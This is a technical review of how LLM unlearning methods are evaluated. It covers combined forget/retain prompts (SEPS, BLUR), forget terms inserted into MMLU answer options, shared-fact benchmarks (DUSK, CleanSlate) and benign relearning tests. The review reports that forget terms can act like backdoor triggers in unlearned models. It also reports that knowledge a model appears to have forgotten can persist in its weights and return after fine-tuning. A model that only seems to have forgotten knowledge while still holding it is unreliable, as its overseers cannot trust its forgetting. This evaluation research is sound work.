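*SEPS* scores both answers in a combined question and tests both orders. Write *RF* for a prompt with the retain question first and *FR* for one with the forget question first. Let *R* be the score of the answer to the retain question and *F* the score of the answer to the forget question, both measured against the original information. The retain inclusion score (RIS) and forget inclusion score (FIS) are averages over the two orders:

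$$\text{RIS}=\frac{R_{RF}+R_{FR}}{2},\qquad \text{FIS}=\frac{F_{RF}+F_{FR}}{2}$$

The separability score is the difference between them, with a floor of zero:

$$\text{SEPS}=\max(\text{RIS}-\text{FIS},\,0)$$

A model that answers every retain question and reveals nothing on any forget question scores 1. The study calculates the score separately using ROUGE, similarity in meaning and a language model's grades, then averages the results.

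Suppose a model handles the first question correctly and then stops. When the retain question comes first, the model answers it and stops, so *R* is 1 and *F* is 0. When the forget question comes first, the model refuses and stops, so both are 0. RIS is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, FIS is 0, and the separability score is 0.5. Testing only the retain-first order would have given this model a perfect score.

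A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 0. These failures have very different consequences, so an evaluation should report RIS and FIS as well as their difference.

The table gives results for six of the ten existing methods the study tested on TOFU with 20 authors to forget. The utility and forgetting scores come from questions asked one at a time. ME trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words on the forget data. DPO trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. GD is ordinary training on the retain data. AP trains on retain questions to keep the original answer more probable than a refusal.

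| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + GD | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| NPO + GD | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| ME + GD | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| DPO + GD | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Refusal training + GD | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Refusal training + AP | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

On single questions, ME + GD is the best of the ten methods by both measures. Its utility of 0.70 understates how well it answers, because utility is an average that includes a truth-ratio component, which is low for every method. Its ROUGE score on retain questions is 0.88. But its separability score is 0.04, so its answers to combined questions contained almost as much of the forget information as of the retain information.

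The printed examples suggest that both amounts were small. They come from the easiest version of the task, with two authors to forget. When the forget question comes first, the ME + GD model repeats a single character. When the retain question comes first, the model begins a sentence about the author's award and then repeats the word "everybody".

None of the ten methods scored above 0.15 on the 20-author task, and the best score on the two-author task was 0.28. All of them did worse than the hypothetical model that stops after the first question. Another test used 180 prompts with up to four retain and four forget questions each. Most of the methods tended to either answer all the questions or refuse them all.

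The study also tested RMU on WMDP, with retain questions that GPT-4 wrote at middle-school level. Separability was low in biology, chemistry and computer security. It was lowest in biology, even though biology had the best average of utility and forgetting on single questions. On MUSE's news articles, no method scored above 0.01. That result is less informative because utility was already 0.32 or lower on single questions.

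### What happens with two retain questions

*SEPS* also includes a control that BLUR lacks, a prompt with two retain questions. If the unlearned model handles that prompt well but fails when a forget question replaces one of the retain questions, having two questions in the prompt cannot by itself explain the failure.

Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or ME all answered a retain question worse when it was paired with a forget question than when it was paired with another retain question, whichever came first. When paired with a forget question, their average retain score fell to about the level of a forget question asked alone.

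Even in the control, refusal-trained models often failed to answer the second of two retain questions, and scored lower on it than on a forget question asked alone. When the prompt contained two forget questions, they revealed more in answer to the first than when it was asked alone. Unlearning had trained them on prompts with one question and one reply, and they did not adapt to two. Much of the damage that Thaker and colleagues found in refusal training may therefore come from the two-question format rather than the forget question.

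The control results come from the two-author version of TOFU, and the study presents them as curves over ten rounds of unlearning. They compare prompts within each unlearned model. An evaluator should put the same prompts to the original model, because some forget questions may distract any model, for example by being long. Let *S<sub>RR</sub>* be the score on a retain question that follows another retain question, and *S<sub>FR</sub>* the score on the same question when it follows a forget question. The damage due to the forget question is then

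$$(S_{RR}-S_{FR})_{\text{unlearned}}-(S_{RR}-S_{FR})_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 0.92 after a retain question and 0.90 after a forget question, while the unlearned model scores 0.75 and 0.30. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.02 to 0.45, so the damage is 0.43. The drop from 0.92 to 0.75 after a retain question is also a fault, but it has a different cause and probably needs a different remedy.

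### Forget terms among the answer options

A prompt can cause problems even if it contains only a term from the forget data rather than a whole forget question. In a second test, Thaker and colleagues took MMLU's four-choice questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. They removed 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might have been a correct answer.

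The original Zephyr model generally did better after the change, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to an algebra question, for example. RMU's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points across MMLU, to almost chance level, and by nearly 30 points in college biology. The drop in virology was smaller, but RMU's accuracy there was already at chance level. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks on the model's activations fell below chance in every subject tested. These results are easier to interpret than BLUR's combined scores because the same change generally helped the original model, which had not unlearned anything.

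BLUR replaces the single term with a list of terms from the forget data. In one example, an algebra question includes "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme, as a wrong option. Hu and colleagues found that RMU's accuracy fell from 0.610 to 0.497, while the accuracy of most other methods changed little. Gradient ascent went from 0.578 to 0.585, NPO from 0.575 to 0.568, and SCRUB from 0.596 to 0.602.

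The experiments on the other three datasets did not include RMU. Models that had unlearned TOFU authors gained about four to five points from the inserted terms, while scores barely changed for models that had unlearned RWKU's famous people. Most of the Harry Potter models scored 26% to 28% even before the terms were inserted, which is close to guessing, so their steady scores are not evidence of robustness.

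*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the "SARS-CoV-2" test on Zephyr with more methods and got a very different result for NPO. The table gives the loss of accuracy on the altered MMLU questions as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. MSE is another penalty for departing from the original predictions on retain data.

| Method | Loss of accuracy (%) |
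|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0 |
| NPO + MSE | 27.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2 |
| DPO + KL | 31.8 |
| SimNPO + KL | 44.4 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 47.9 |
| NPO + KL | 50.9 |
| DPO + MSE | 58.4 |

For an original model that gets about 58% on MMLU, a relative loss of 58.4% leaves 24%, the level of guessing. RMU's 19% loss is about 11 points, which matches the BLUR result and is much less than the 28 points in the first study. But NPO with a KL penalty lost half of the original accuracy here, although it gained almost two points in BLUR. The inserted term may not have caused all of these losses, because they include any accuracy that a method had already lost on ordinary MMLU questions.

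The two teams also explain their results differently. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent and NPO make forget terms improbable, so that a wrong option containing one is easier to reject. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning turns forget terms into triggers, much like a backdoor an attacker hides in a model. With RMU, a forget term among the answer options of an otherwise harmless prompt produces some of the random activations meant for forget text.

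In their model of this effect, the term adds noise with variance η to the numbers *z* that represent the prompt inside the network:

$$z' = z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\eta I)$$

The output then shifts by a random amount whose variance is approximately

$$\eta\,J^{\top}J$$

where *J* measures how strongly the output responds to changes in *z*. More noise makes the answer more random. One prediction is that RMU should do worse on the altered questions when its random target vector is longer, and Dang and colleagues found this when they varied the length. The setting may therefore explain some of the differences between the RMU results. The assumption that the noise is random and centred on zero is less secure, because it rests on a plot of the changes in just two dimensions.

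Both effects could be real and work against each other, and which one is stronger could depend on the term and on how strongly the model has unlearned. Dang and colleagues always inserted one very common term, while Hu and colleagues drew from a long list that presumably includes rarer ones. The teams also trained their models separately. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear whether NPO is robust to inserted terms. An evaluator should test several terms, some common in the forget data and some rare, and run the same altered questions on the original model.

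The misfiring can be reduced without undoing the forgetting. When Dang and colleagues added random noise to the targets for the retain data during unlearning, RMU and its variants recovered on average 66% of the lost accuracy, and the preference-based methods recovered 52%. Scores on the WMDP questions stayed about the same.

Putting a virus among the options of an algebra question is artificial. Peleg and colleagues wrote more natural questions for a model that had unlearned the Challenger shuttle disaster, asking about harmless things that share the name "Challenger". On their full set of such questions, the original model scored 70% and the RMU model 56%, a much larger drop than RMU caused on general knowledge. Gradient difference lowered the score to 42%, but it also lowered the general knowledge score by 22 points, so the word "Challenger" cannot explain the whole loss.

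### Overlap in the prompt without overlap in the knowledge

BLUR aims to make forget and retain sets overlap, but its combined questions put unrelated subjects in the same prompt, so the knowledge they test does not overlap. For example, the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom does not depend on anything in *Harry Potter*. Hu and colleagues deliberately rejected RWKU's own near questions as too closely related to the people the model should forget, and asked GPT-4o for subjects unrelated to any of those people.

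Combined questions therefore test whether a model can keep two requests apart. A method also needs to pass near questions, which test whether removing one fact damages a related one. A developer could pass BLUR's combined questions by splitting each prompt into its numbered parts and sending them to the model separately. This would help users who ask two questions at once, but it would not restore any virology the model had lost.

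In the paper introducing BLUR, Hu and colleagues give a better example of overlapping knowledge, the question of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraine. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so the question doesn't divide into a forget part and a retain part.

Their appendix includes a partial test of this kind, with 50 questions that compare *Harry Potter* with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring reflect the corrupting influence of power. The models had unlearned only *Harry Potter*. A language model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for avoiding information about *Harry Potter* and one for giving correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers received full marks for forgetting, but more than 80% scored below 3 for retention. With gradient ascent or NPO plus a KL penalty, more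 than half scored 1. The gradient ascent model only repeated the question about the wand and the ring.

Again, there are no grades for the original model, and its printed answer about the ring wrongly claims that the One Ring is not a physical object. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect facts that the small model never knew. Hu and colleagues also say it is unclear what an ideal answer would be. A retrained model might discuss the ring and invent something about the wand, which would meet the standard but not help a reader much.

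### How common such prompts are

*SEPS* says that forget and retain questions often appear together in real prompts, but neither it nor the other studies report how often, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown. How common such prompts are probably depends on their form. Few people ask for two unrelated facts in a numbered list, except perhaps when they copy questions from a worksheet. They are more likely to mention a removed topic in passing, in a pasted article or earlier in a long conversation. *SEPS* did not test multi-turn conversations, which it lists as a limitation.

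How often harmless prompts contain forget terms also depends on the topic. "SARS-CoV-2" must appear in many harmless medical questions, while the name of a private person who has asked for erasure would appear in very few. Suppose a forget term lowers accuracy by 28 points, as in the RMU test, and one prompt in 500 contains such a term. Average accuracy then falls by less than 0.1 points, too little for most developers to notice. In a virology department where half of the prompts contain one, it falls by 14 points. A company that already runs a model can estimate how often these terms appear by searching a sample of its users' prompts for terms from the forget data. It can then use some of the harmless prompts it finds as test questions, which would be more realistic than any of the combined questions above.

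## Deciding what should survive when both sets state the same fact

When the forget and retain sets are disjoint, an evaluator doesn't have to decide what should happen to a fact that appears in both. Outside benchmarks, documents often repeat the same facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) imagine a newspaper report that a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Tokyo on a Monday, and a Wikipedia article that describes the same earthquake in different words. If the newspaper asks a developer to remove its report from a model, whether the model should still know about the earthquake depends on the purpose of the removal.

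### Removing data and removing a capability

Data removal aims to undo the effect that certain documents had on the model, so the retrained model shows which facts should survive. Its training text lacks the newspaper's report but includes the Wikipedia article, so it can answer questions about the earthquake, and the unlearned model should be able to as well. The unlearned model should lose only the newspaper's wording and any details found nowhere else.

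The same comparison works for skills. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. Suppose that after unlearning, the model fails the questions in that collection but still solves other hard problems. If a model retrained without those examples could solve them too, the skill may stay. If not, unlearning has failed, even though the model fails the original questions.

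A retrained model may learn a shared fact only weakly if the developer removed most of the documents that state it, such as ninety-nine out of a hundred. Evaluators should therefore compare the unlearned model's scores with the retrained model's, rather than expect every shared fact to survive intact.

Capability removal is meant to stop a model from helping with something, wherever it learned how. No list of documents defines the target, so there is no model retrained without those documents to compare with, and someone has to decide what the target includes. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Even a single fact can be hard to isolate. Yoon, Jun and No point out that if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still mention that the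 Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

Thaker and colleagues propose keeping the word "unlearning" for data removal. They would use "censorship" or "alignment" for suppressing a general topic, or harmful information that may never have been in the training data. They don't object to this work, but want researchers to make clear which problem they are addressing. Yoon, Jun and No make a similar proposal with more terms, including suppression, editing and refusal. By their definition, WMDP and RWKU test suppression, not unlearning.

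*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that treating removing data and suppressing outputs as interchangeable creates confusion about what unlearning can do to meet legal requirements. Suppose a man asks a company to erase a web page that gives his address from its training data. If another page in the data also gives the address, a model retrained without the first page can still reveal it. An output filter would hide the address but leave the first page's influence on the model. The company has to know which result the law requires before it can choose a method or a test.

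### The Botox question

Hu and colleagues discuss a question about Botox and migraine that could belong in either the forget set or the retain set, because the toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon. They conclude that it is unclear how a good unlearned model should answer it.

If the aim were data removal, the unlearned model should keep whatever a model retrained without the forget data would know. Suppose the forget data consisted of a hundred research papers on the toxin. The retrained model would almost certainly still learn about the treatment from health advice and news articles, so losing that knowledge during unlearning would be collateral damage.

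When the goal is to remove a capability, a developer could defend several boundaries between what the model should forget and what it should keep. Most people would want the model to know that doctors use Botox for migraine. But a pharmacology student might also ask how botulinum toxin, the active ingredient, blocks nerve signals, what dose is dangerous and how manufacturers purify it. Each answer would be more useful for making a weapon than the last, and the training text doesn't show where to draw the boundary.

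An evaluator cannot avoid this judgement but can record it. Specialists should sort the questions into forget and retain before anyone runs an unlearning method, and the evaluator should report results separately for the questions the specialists disagree about. Otherwise a developer can look at the results and reclassify every lost answer as intended forgetting.

### Forgetting a person but not the neighbours

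RWKU targets people instead of topics, partly because Jin and colleagues expected this to set a clear boundary on what to remove. In their Stephen King example, unlearning should remove the model's knowledge of who wrote *The Shining* but not of who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The boundary is unclear when a fact links two things, because the fact belongs to both. King wrote *The Shining*, which is a fact about him and one of the main facts about the novel. Some of RWKU's forget questions give information about the person and ask for the name. If the novel counts as a neighbour, a model cannot forget everything about King and still keep everything about the novel, because that includes who wrote it.

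It is also hard to think of a set of documents whose removal would produce the required model, because articles about the film often mention that King wrote the novel. A model retrained without any of these articles may no longer learn who plays Jack Torrance, but a model retrained with them will still learn who wrote the book. A developer could remove only the sentences about King from each article, but RWKU supplies no forget data and so doesn't specify which sentences those would be.

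Thaker and colleagues make a similar criticism of RWKU. Its scoring assumes that the forget and near questions are disjoint, but no one can tell how far the forget data's influence extends unless that data is specified. It may therefore be impossible for a model to forget the answers to one set while retaining the answers to the other. They add that none of RWKU's baseline methods does well on both sets.

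The table gives some of Jin and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 100 people whom the model had to forget one at a time. The forget and near scores are ROUGE-L recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Forget | Near | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8 |
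| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

These results do not prove that the demands conflict. Gradient ascent and DPO have the same forget score, but gradient ascent keeps 24 points more near knowledge, so much of DPO's loss must be avoidable. The last row suggests a conflict more strongly. This method only instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. The near score still falls by 35 points, and damaged weights cannot be the cause because the method leaves the weights unchanged. The model may have applied the instruction too broadly, or the instruction may not have made clear which facts belong to the person and which to the neighbours.

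Peleg and colleagues define the unlearning target as a list of facts instead of a person or topic. They used a language model to extract 25 facts for each of four topics, then checked the facts with another model and by hand. For two of the topics, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the model should forget the sensitive details but still know who the person is. They reason that the retain set determines what the model is supposed to forget, so a benchmark has to mark the boundary between the forget and retain sets in detail.

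They also count a fact as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in reply to any version of the question, including reversed questions and indirect ones that don't name the topic. This matters for linking facts. In one test on the Challenger disaster, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after NPO revealed 16% of the facts in reply to direct questions but 92% in reply to reversed ones. A list of facts lets critics see exactly where the boundary is, though it doesn't justify putting it there.

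### DUSK

Jeung and colleagues built DUSK, a benchmark that tests data removal when the forget and retain data share facts. GPT-4 invented 120 professors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, on details such as birthplace, department, laboratory and hobby. At first many of the answers were the same; almost 40% of the graduation years, for example, were 2010. Jeung and colleagues revised the prompts four times to get more variety, which makes it harder for a model to guess an answer it never learned.

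They then arranged the professors in five documents, each written in a different style: a career timeline, a feature story, an interview, a news report with the main facts first, and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents. One of them is Tadao Miyashimizu, and every document mentions his hobby, ikebana (Japanese flower arranging), in different words. The other 60 professors are divided evenly, so each document has 12 who appear nowhere else.

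One document is the forget data and the other four are the retain data, which creates three groups of questions. Unique forget questions are about the 12 professors who appear only in the forget document, and the model should forget these professors. Shared questions are about the 60 professors who appear in every document, and unique retain questions are about professors who appear in only one of the four retain documents. The model should remember the professors in both of these groups.

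Jeung and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents to produce the original model, and on only the four retain documents to produce the retrained model. They tested nine versions of unlearning, five of which appear in the table. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages, then edits the weights as in the task-vector method. The first three scores use ROUGE-L. General ability is the average score on six standard tests.

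| Model | Unique forget | Shared | Unique retain | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The retrained model shows that the task is possible in principle. It has almost no knowledge of the 12 professors in the forget group and almost as much knowledge of the shared ones as the original model. None of the nine unlearning methods came close to matching it. The lowest unique forget score among them was 24.3, and the highest shared score was 74.0.

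The experiment's stopping rule accounts for part of the fall in unique retain knowledge. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) that left its unique retain score below 70, so every method had to finish at least 14.8 points below the retrained model. They chose this rule to compare methods at similar levels of retained knowledge, but scores can fall a lot in one epoch, and the final scores range from 50.7 to 69.6. For example, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO but also ended 17 points lower on unique retain questions, so the table doesn't show which of the two is more selective.

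The comparison between shared and unique retain knowledge is more informative. The retrained model doesn't score equally well on the two groups, so it helps to express each loss as a share of its score:

$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{\text{retrained}-\text{unlearned}}{\text{retrained}}$$

Gradient ascent's shared score is 47.6 points below the retrained model's, a relative loss of 48%, and its unique retain score is 32.3 points below, a loss of 38%. For NPO, the gaps are 24.9 and 15.2 points, or 25% and 18%. Both methods did more harm to facts that the forget document also states than to facts it never mentions. The stopping rule cannot explain this difference, because it depends only on the unique retain score. RMU is the only exception among the nine methods, with relative losses of about 25% on both groups.

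The gradient account predicts the larger loss of shared facts. Gradient ascent on the forget document makes every sentence in it less probable, including the one about Miyashimizu's hobby. The method has no information about which facts other documents support.

A real request could be harder than DUSK. According to the paper's appendix, each document contains one profile of every shared professor but five profiles of every unique professor, one in each style. Each pass through the forget document therefore includes five times as many profiles of a unique professor as of a shared one. Even a method that can't distinguish the two groups would probably forget the unique professors faster. In a newspaper report, by contrast, a widely known fact and an exclusive detail may each get one sentence.

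Shared facts also change what counts as a good score on other tests. Jeung and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a passage from the forget document and compared its continuation with the real one. The original model's ROUGE-L score was 0.64. The retrained model scored 0.35 because it still has information about most of the professors and so uses some of the same words. Gradient ascent scored 0.22, overshooting the retrained model as it did on MUSE's news articles.

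The same applies to membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. After ideal unlearning, the forget document should still look more familiar to the model than new text, because other documents contain many of the same facts. DUSK therefore scores the retrained model at zero. The original model scores −100%, and a positive score means that a method has removed too much. Gradient ascent scored 86.1%, NPO −45.0% and RMU −98.6%. By this test, RMU left almost the full trace of the forget document in the model, even though the model's answers about the 12 professors had become much worse.

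After gradient ascent, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, was 12.5%, compared with 26.8% for the retrained model. Most of the other five general-ability scores changed by less than two points, so the average fell by only three.

Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that invented profiles may lack the variety of real text and that actual forget and retain data may not divide so neatly. DUSK also tests only the removal of whole documents. Its scores measure success at data removal, and a developer with another aim would interpret them differently. If the goal were to remove everything the forget document states, the lowest shared score would be best, and TAU would go from worst to best on that measure.

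### Choosing the forget data

DUSK supplies the forget data, but a real request may only name a person or a book. Someone then has to choose the text to train on, and that choice also affects what survives. Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on two kinds of text about the same famous people. Descriptions that the model itself had written gave a forget score of 41.9 and a near score of 79.0. Wikipedia passages gave almost the same forget score, 41.4, but a near score of only 68.1. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia passages covered more about each person but also contained a lot of irrelevant information.

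In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete and overly broad requests under controlled conditions. They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and split 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the answers to two of the groups, but the request covered only one of those two. The model had never learned the facts in the third group.

The first experiment applied gradient ascent only to the facts that the model knew and the request covered. ROUGE-L on these facts fell from 0.99 to 0.42. On the omitted facts about the same authors it fell to 0.63, about the same as on facts about other authors (0.64). Unlearning some facts about a person therefore caused only general damage to the omitted ones and did not specifically remove them.

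In the second experiment, the forget data also included the facts the model had never learned. The average probability of correct answers about other authors was 0.41 after unlearning, compared with 0.66 in the first experiment. Kim and colleagues call this severe damage, but the written answers scored only slightly lower, with a ROUGE-L of 0.61 instead of 0.64. A developer can still avoid some needless harm by first asking the original model about each fact and leaving those it doesn't know out of the forget data.

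In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study the choice of forget data on a larger scale with the CleanSlate benchmark, which contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the American charts. A request names some of these works, and the model should stop reproducing them word for word but still answer factual questions about them, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. Whoever chooses the forget data has the full text of the works and can search a large collection of training documents.

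The search is difficult because popular texts are quoted in unrelated documents. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a computer program, a newspaper article about a flash mob and a restaurant review. In one collection of training text, Jha and colleagues found matches of at least five words that together covered 94% of the song and came from at least 147 documents. A work can also quote older text. A recent song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so removing every copy of the song would leave the poem in the training data. If the model can still recite those lines, it is unclear whether it is reproducing the song or the poem.

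To measure reproduction, Jha and colleagues gave a model 100 characters of a work and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. They called a passage extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. They usually asked each model to forget 50 works, then counted the extractable passages that remained in those works and in all the others.

They tried three ways of searching for forget data, two based on keywords and one on exact matches. With SimNPO as the unlearning method, all three produced weak forgetting that was not selective. On average across six models, the number of extractable passages fell by 21% to 22% in the requested works and by 23% to 26% in the other works.

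Jha and colleagues then used the test passages themselves as forget data. This shows what happens when the forget data covers the target completely, though it is not a practical method because it trains on the test. The number of extractable passages fell by 99.4% in the requested works and by 86.3% in the others, and average scores on general tests dropped by 5.5 points.

These results suggest that narrow forget data suppresses too little and broad forget data damages other content, but the unlearning method matters as much as the data. The next table gives averages for three of the models, with rows grouped by forget data.

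| Forget data | Method | Reduction in requested works | Reduction in other works | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

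With UNDIAL, forget data from the keyword search suppressed almost as much of the requested text as the test passages did, so the search had found enough for strong forgetting. In every row where the requested works were heavily suppressed, the other works were too. Better forget data may therefore not be enough to make these methods selective.

The amount of forget data also differed. For Llama-3.1-8B, this keyword search produced 2,901 passages, compared with 8,513 test passages. For the largest model, the figures were 2,737 and 67,323. Each method used a fixed number of passes, so more passages meant more training steps, and some of the effect of the test passages may come from their quantity. Every run used the same retain data, Wikipedia passages very different from song lyrics, which probably did little to protect the other songs.

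Whether losing other lyrics is harmful again depends on the aim. A model retrained without the requested works could still recite the others, so CleanSlate counts the loss as damage. A company worried about copyright might welcome it, especially with UNDIAL and the test passages, where accuracy on questions about the works' content fell by only 2.6 points. But most of the books in CleanSlate come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and a student might reasonably want the model to quote one of them exactly.

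## Checking whether related training text brings knowledge back

A benchmark can miss harmless knowledge that unlearning has destroyed, and it can also count knowledge as forgotten when the model still holds it. A low forget score only shows that the model has stopped giving the right answers. To check whether the knowledge is still in the weights, evaluators can briefly train the unlearned model on harmless text that doesn't contain the answers, then ask the forget questions again. If the answers return, they probably came from the model and not from the text. Researchers call this benign relearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists relearning, on related text or on part of the forget data, among the frequently used robustness tests.

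Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents. A hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on medical articles, for example, may unintentionally undo some of the unlearning.

### Why distant sets never reveal this

The gradient account of collateral damage also covers relearning. One step of ordinary training on a text *d* moves the weights against that text's gradient, so the loss on a forget question *f* changes by about

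$$\Delta L_f \approx -\eta\, g_f\cdot g_d$$

If the two gradients align, training on the harmless text makes the forgotten answer more probable again. Unlearning therefore does the most damage to much the same material that is most likely to reverse it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model of training, in which training on related text can make answers containing the removed knowledge more likely, even if the text includes none of the deleted samples. That derivation applies to knowledge a model gained through fine-tuning, not through its original training.

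A benchmark with distant forget and retain sets contains no related text of this kind. Encyclopedia articles on unrelated subjects have gradients nearly perpendicular to those of the forget questions, so further training on them should barely change the forget score. Most benchmarks also test the model only once, right after unlearning, with no further training.

### Telling relearning from learning

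*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced benign relearning and required that the training text not answer the test questions. Lynch and colleagues had earlier trained on the first three Harry Potter novels, which directly answer some of the questions, so their model could have learned those answers again from the novels.

One of the 2024 experiments used TOFU's invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose books include "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After gradient ascent, the small model Phi-1.5 gave the second title as "Tensor Law". Hu, Fu and colleagues then trained it on questions that mention only the first book, and it produced "Le Petit Sultan" again. Nobody could guess that title, so it must have survived in the weights. In this test and a similar one on Harry Potter, more than 70% of the missing names came back when unlearning had been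 light. Fewer came back after longer unlearning. But the training text in both tests came from the forget data, so these results are only weak evidence of what harmless text from elsewhere would do.

Training text can also raise a model's forget score without containing the answers or reviving any knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and had never seen these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The model had presumably picked up patterns in how the questions and options were written.

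The best safeguard is to put a retrained model, which never saw the forget data, through the same later training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for a different kind of model, one that stores facts as links between entities. Suppose an unlearned model's forget score rises from 0.12 to 0.30, while a retrained model's rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The unlearned model has gained more, but both end at the same score, so there is no sign of leftover knowledge. If the unlearned model had reached 0.50, the extra 0.20 would be hard to explain except by leftover knowledge.

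### BLUR's three grades of text

BLUR adds relearning text to three of its four datasets. Hu and colleagues added none to the fourth, TOFU, because its people are invented and it is hard to grade how closely other text relates to them.

| Dataset | Loosely related | Broader or more distant subject | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Text about Harry Potter himself | Wizards and magic | Lorem ipsum |
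| WMDP | General background to some of the questions | College biology | Lorem ipsum |
| RWKU | Films and celebrities | Car brands | Lorem ipsum |

Lorem ipsum is meaningless Latin-like text that printers use to fill a page. After training the model on each text, Hu and colleagues asked the forget questions again and scored the answers by ROUGE-L, as they did for the combined questions. A higher score means more of the original wording has returned.

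| Dataset and method | Before | Loosely related | Broader subject | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
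| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better the more closely the text relates to the forget set. The Harry Potter and WMDP rows fit this conclusion well, but the RWKU rows fit it less well. In RWKU, text about car brands revived almost as much knowledge about famous people as text about films and celebrities did, and after NPO it revived slightly more. They also state that relearning raised the score for every dataset and method, but filler text lowered all three RWKU scores.

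### Returning knowledge or returning fluency

Training on filler text, which contains no biology, raised the WMDP score after gradient ascent from 0.122 to 0.155, or about one more matching word in a 30-word answer. Before this training, the unlearned model wrote badly broken text. Its perplexity on the forget questions was 229, compared with 1.5 for the original model. A printed answer from a closely related model is full of slashes and asterisks. Ordinary training on almost any text probably makes such symbols less likely, and some of the common words that replace them will match the reference answer by chance.

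The Harry Potter results support this explanation. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO had perplexities below 2, and filler hardly changed their scores. The SCRUB model had a perplexity of 14, and filler raised its score from 0.183 to 0.300. RWKU is an exception, where SCRUB's perplexity was 9 but filler made the score worse. Perplexity is also an imperfect guide to fluency. *ReLearn* (2025) points out that repetitive text can have low perplexity.

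The filler score gives a rough estimate of how much of the recovery comes from repaired fluency. For Harry Potter after gradient ascent, the score is still 0.20 higher with loosely related text than with filler, which is too much to dismiss. For WMDP, it is only 0.012 higher with college biology text. Filler may understate the fluency effect, because English prose should repair a model's English better than mock Latin does.

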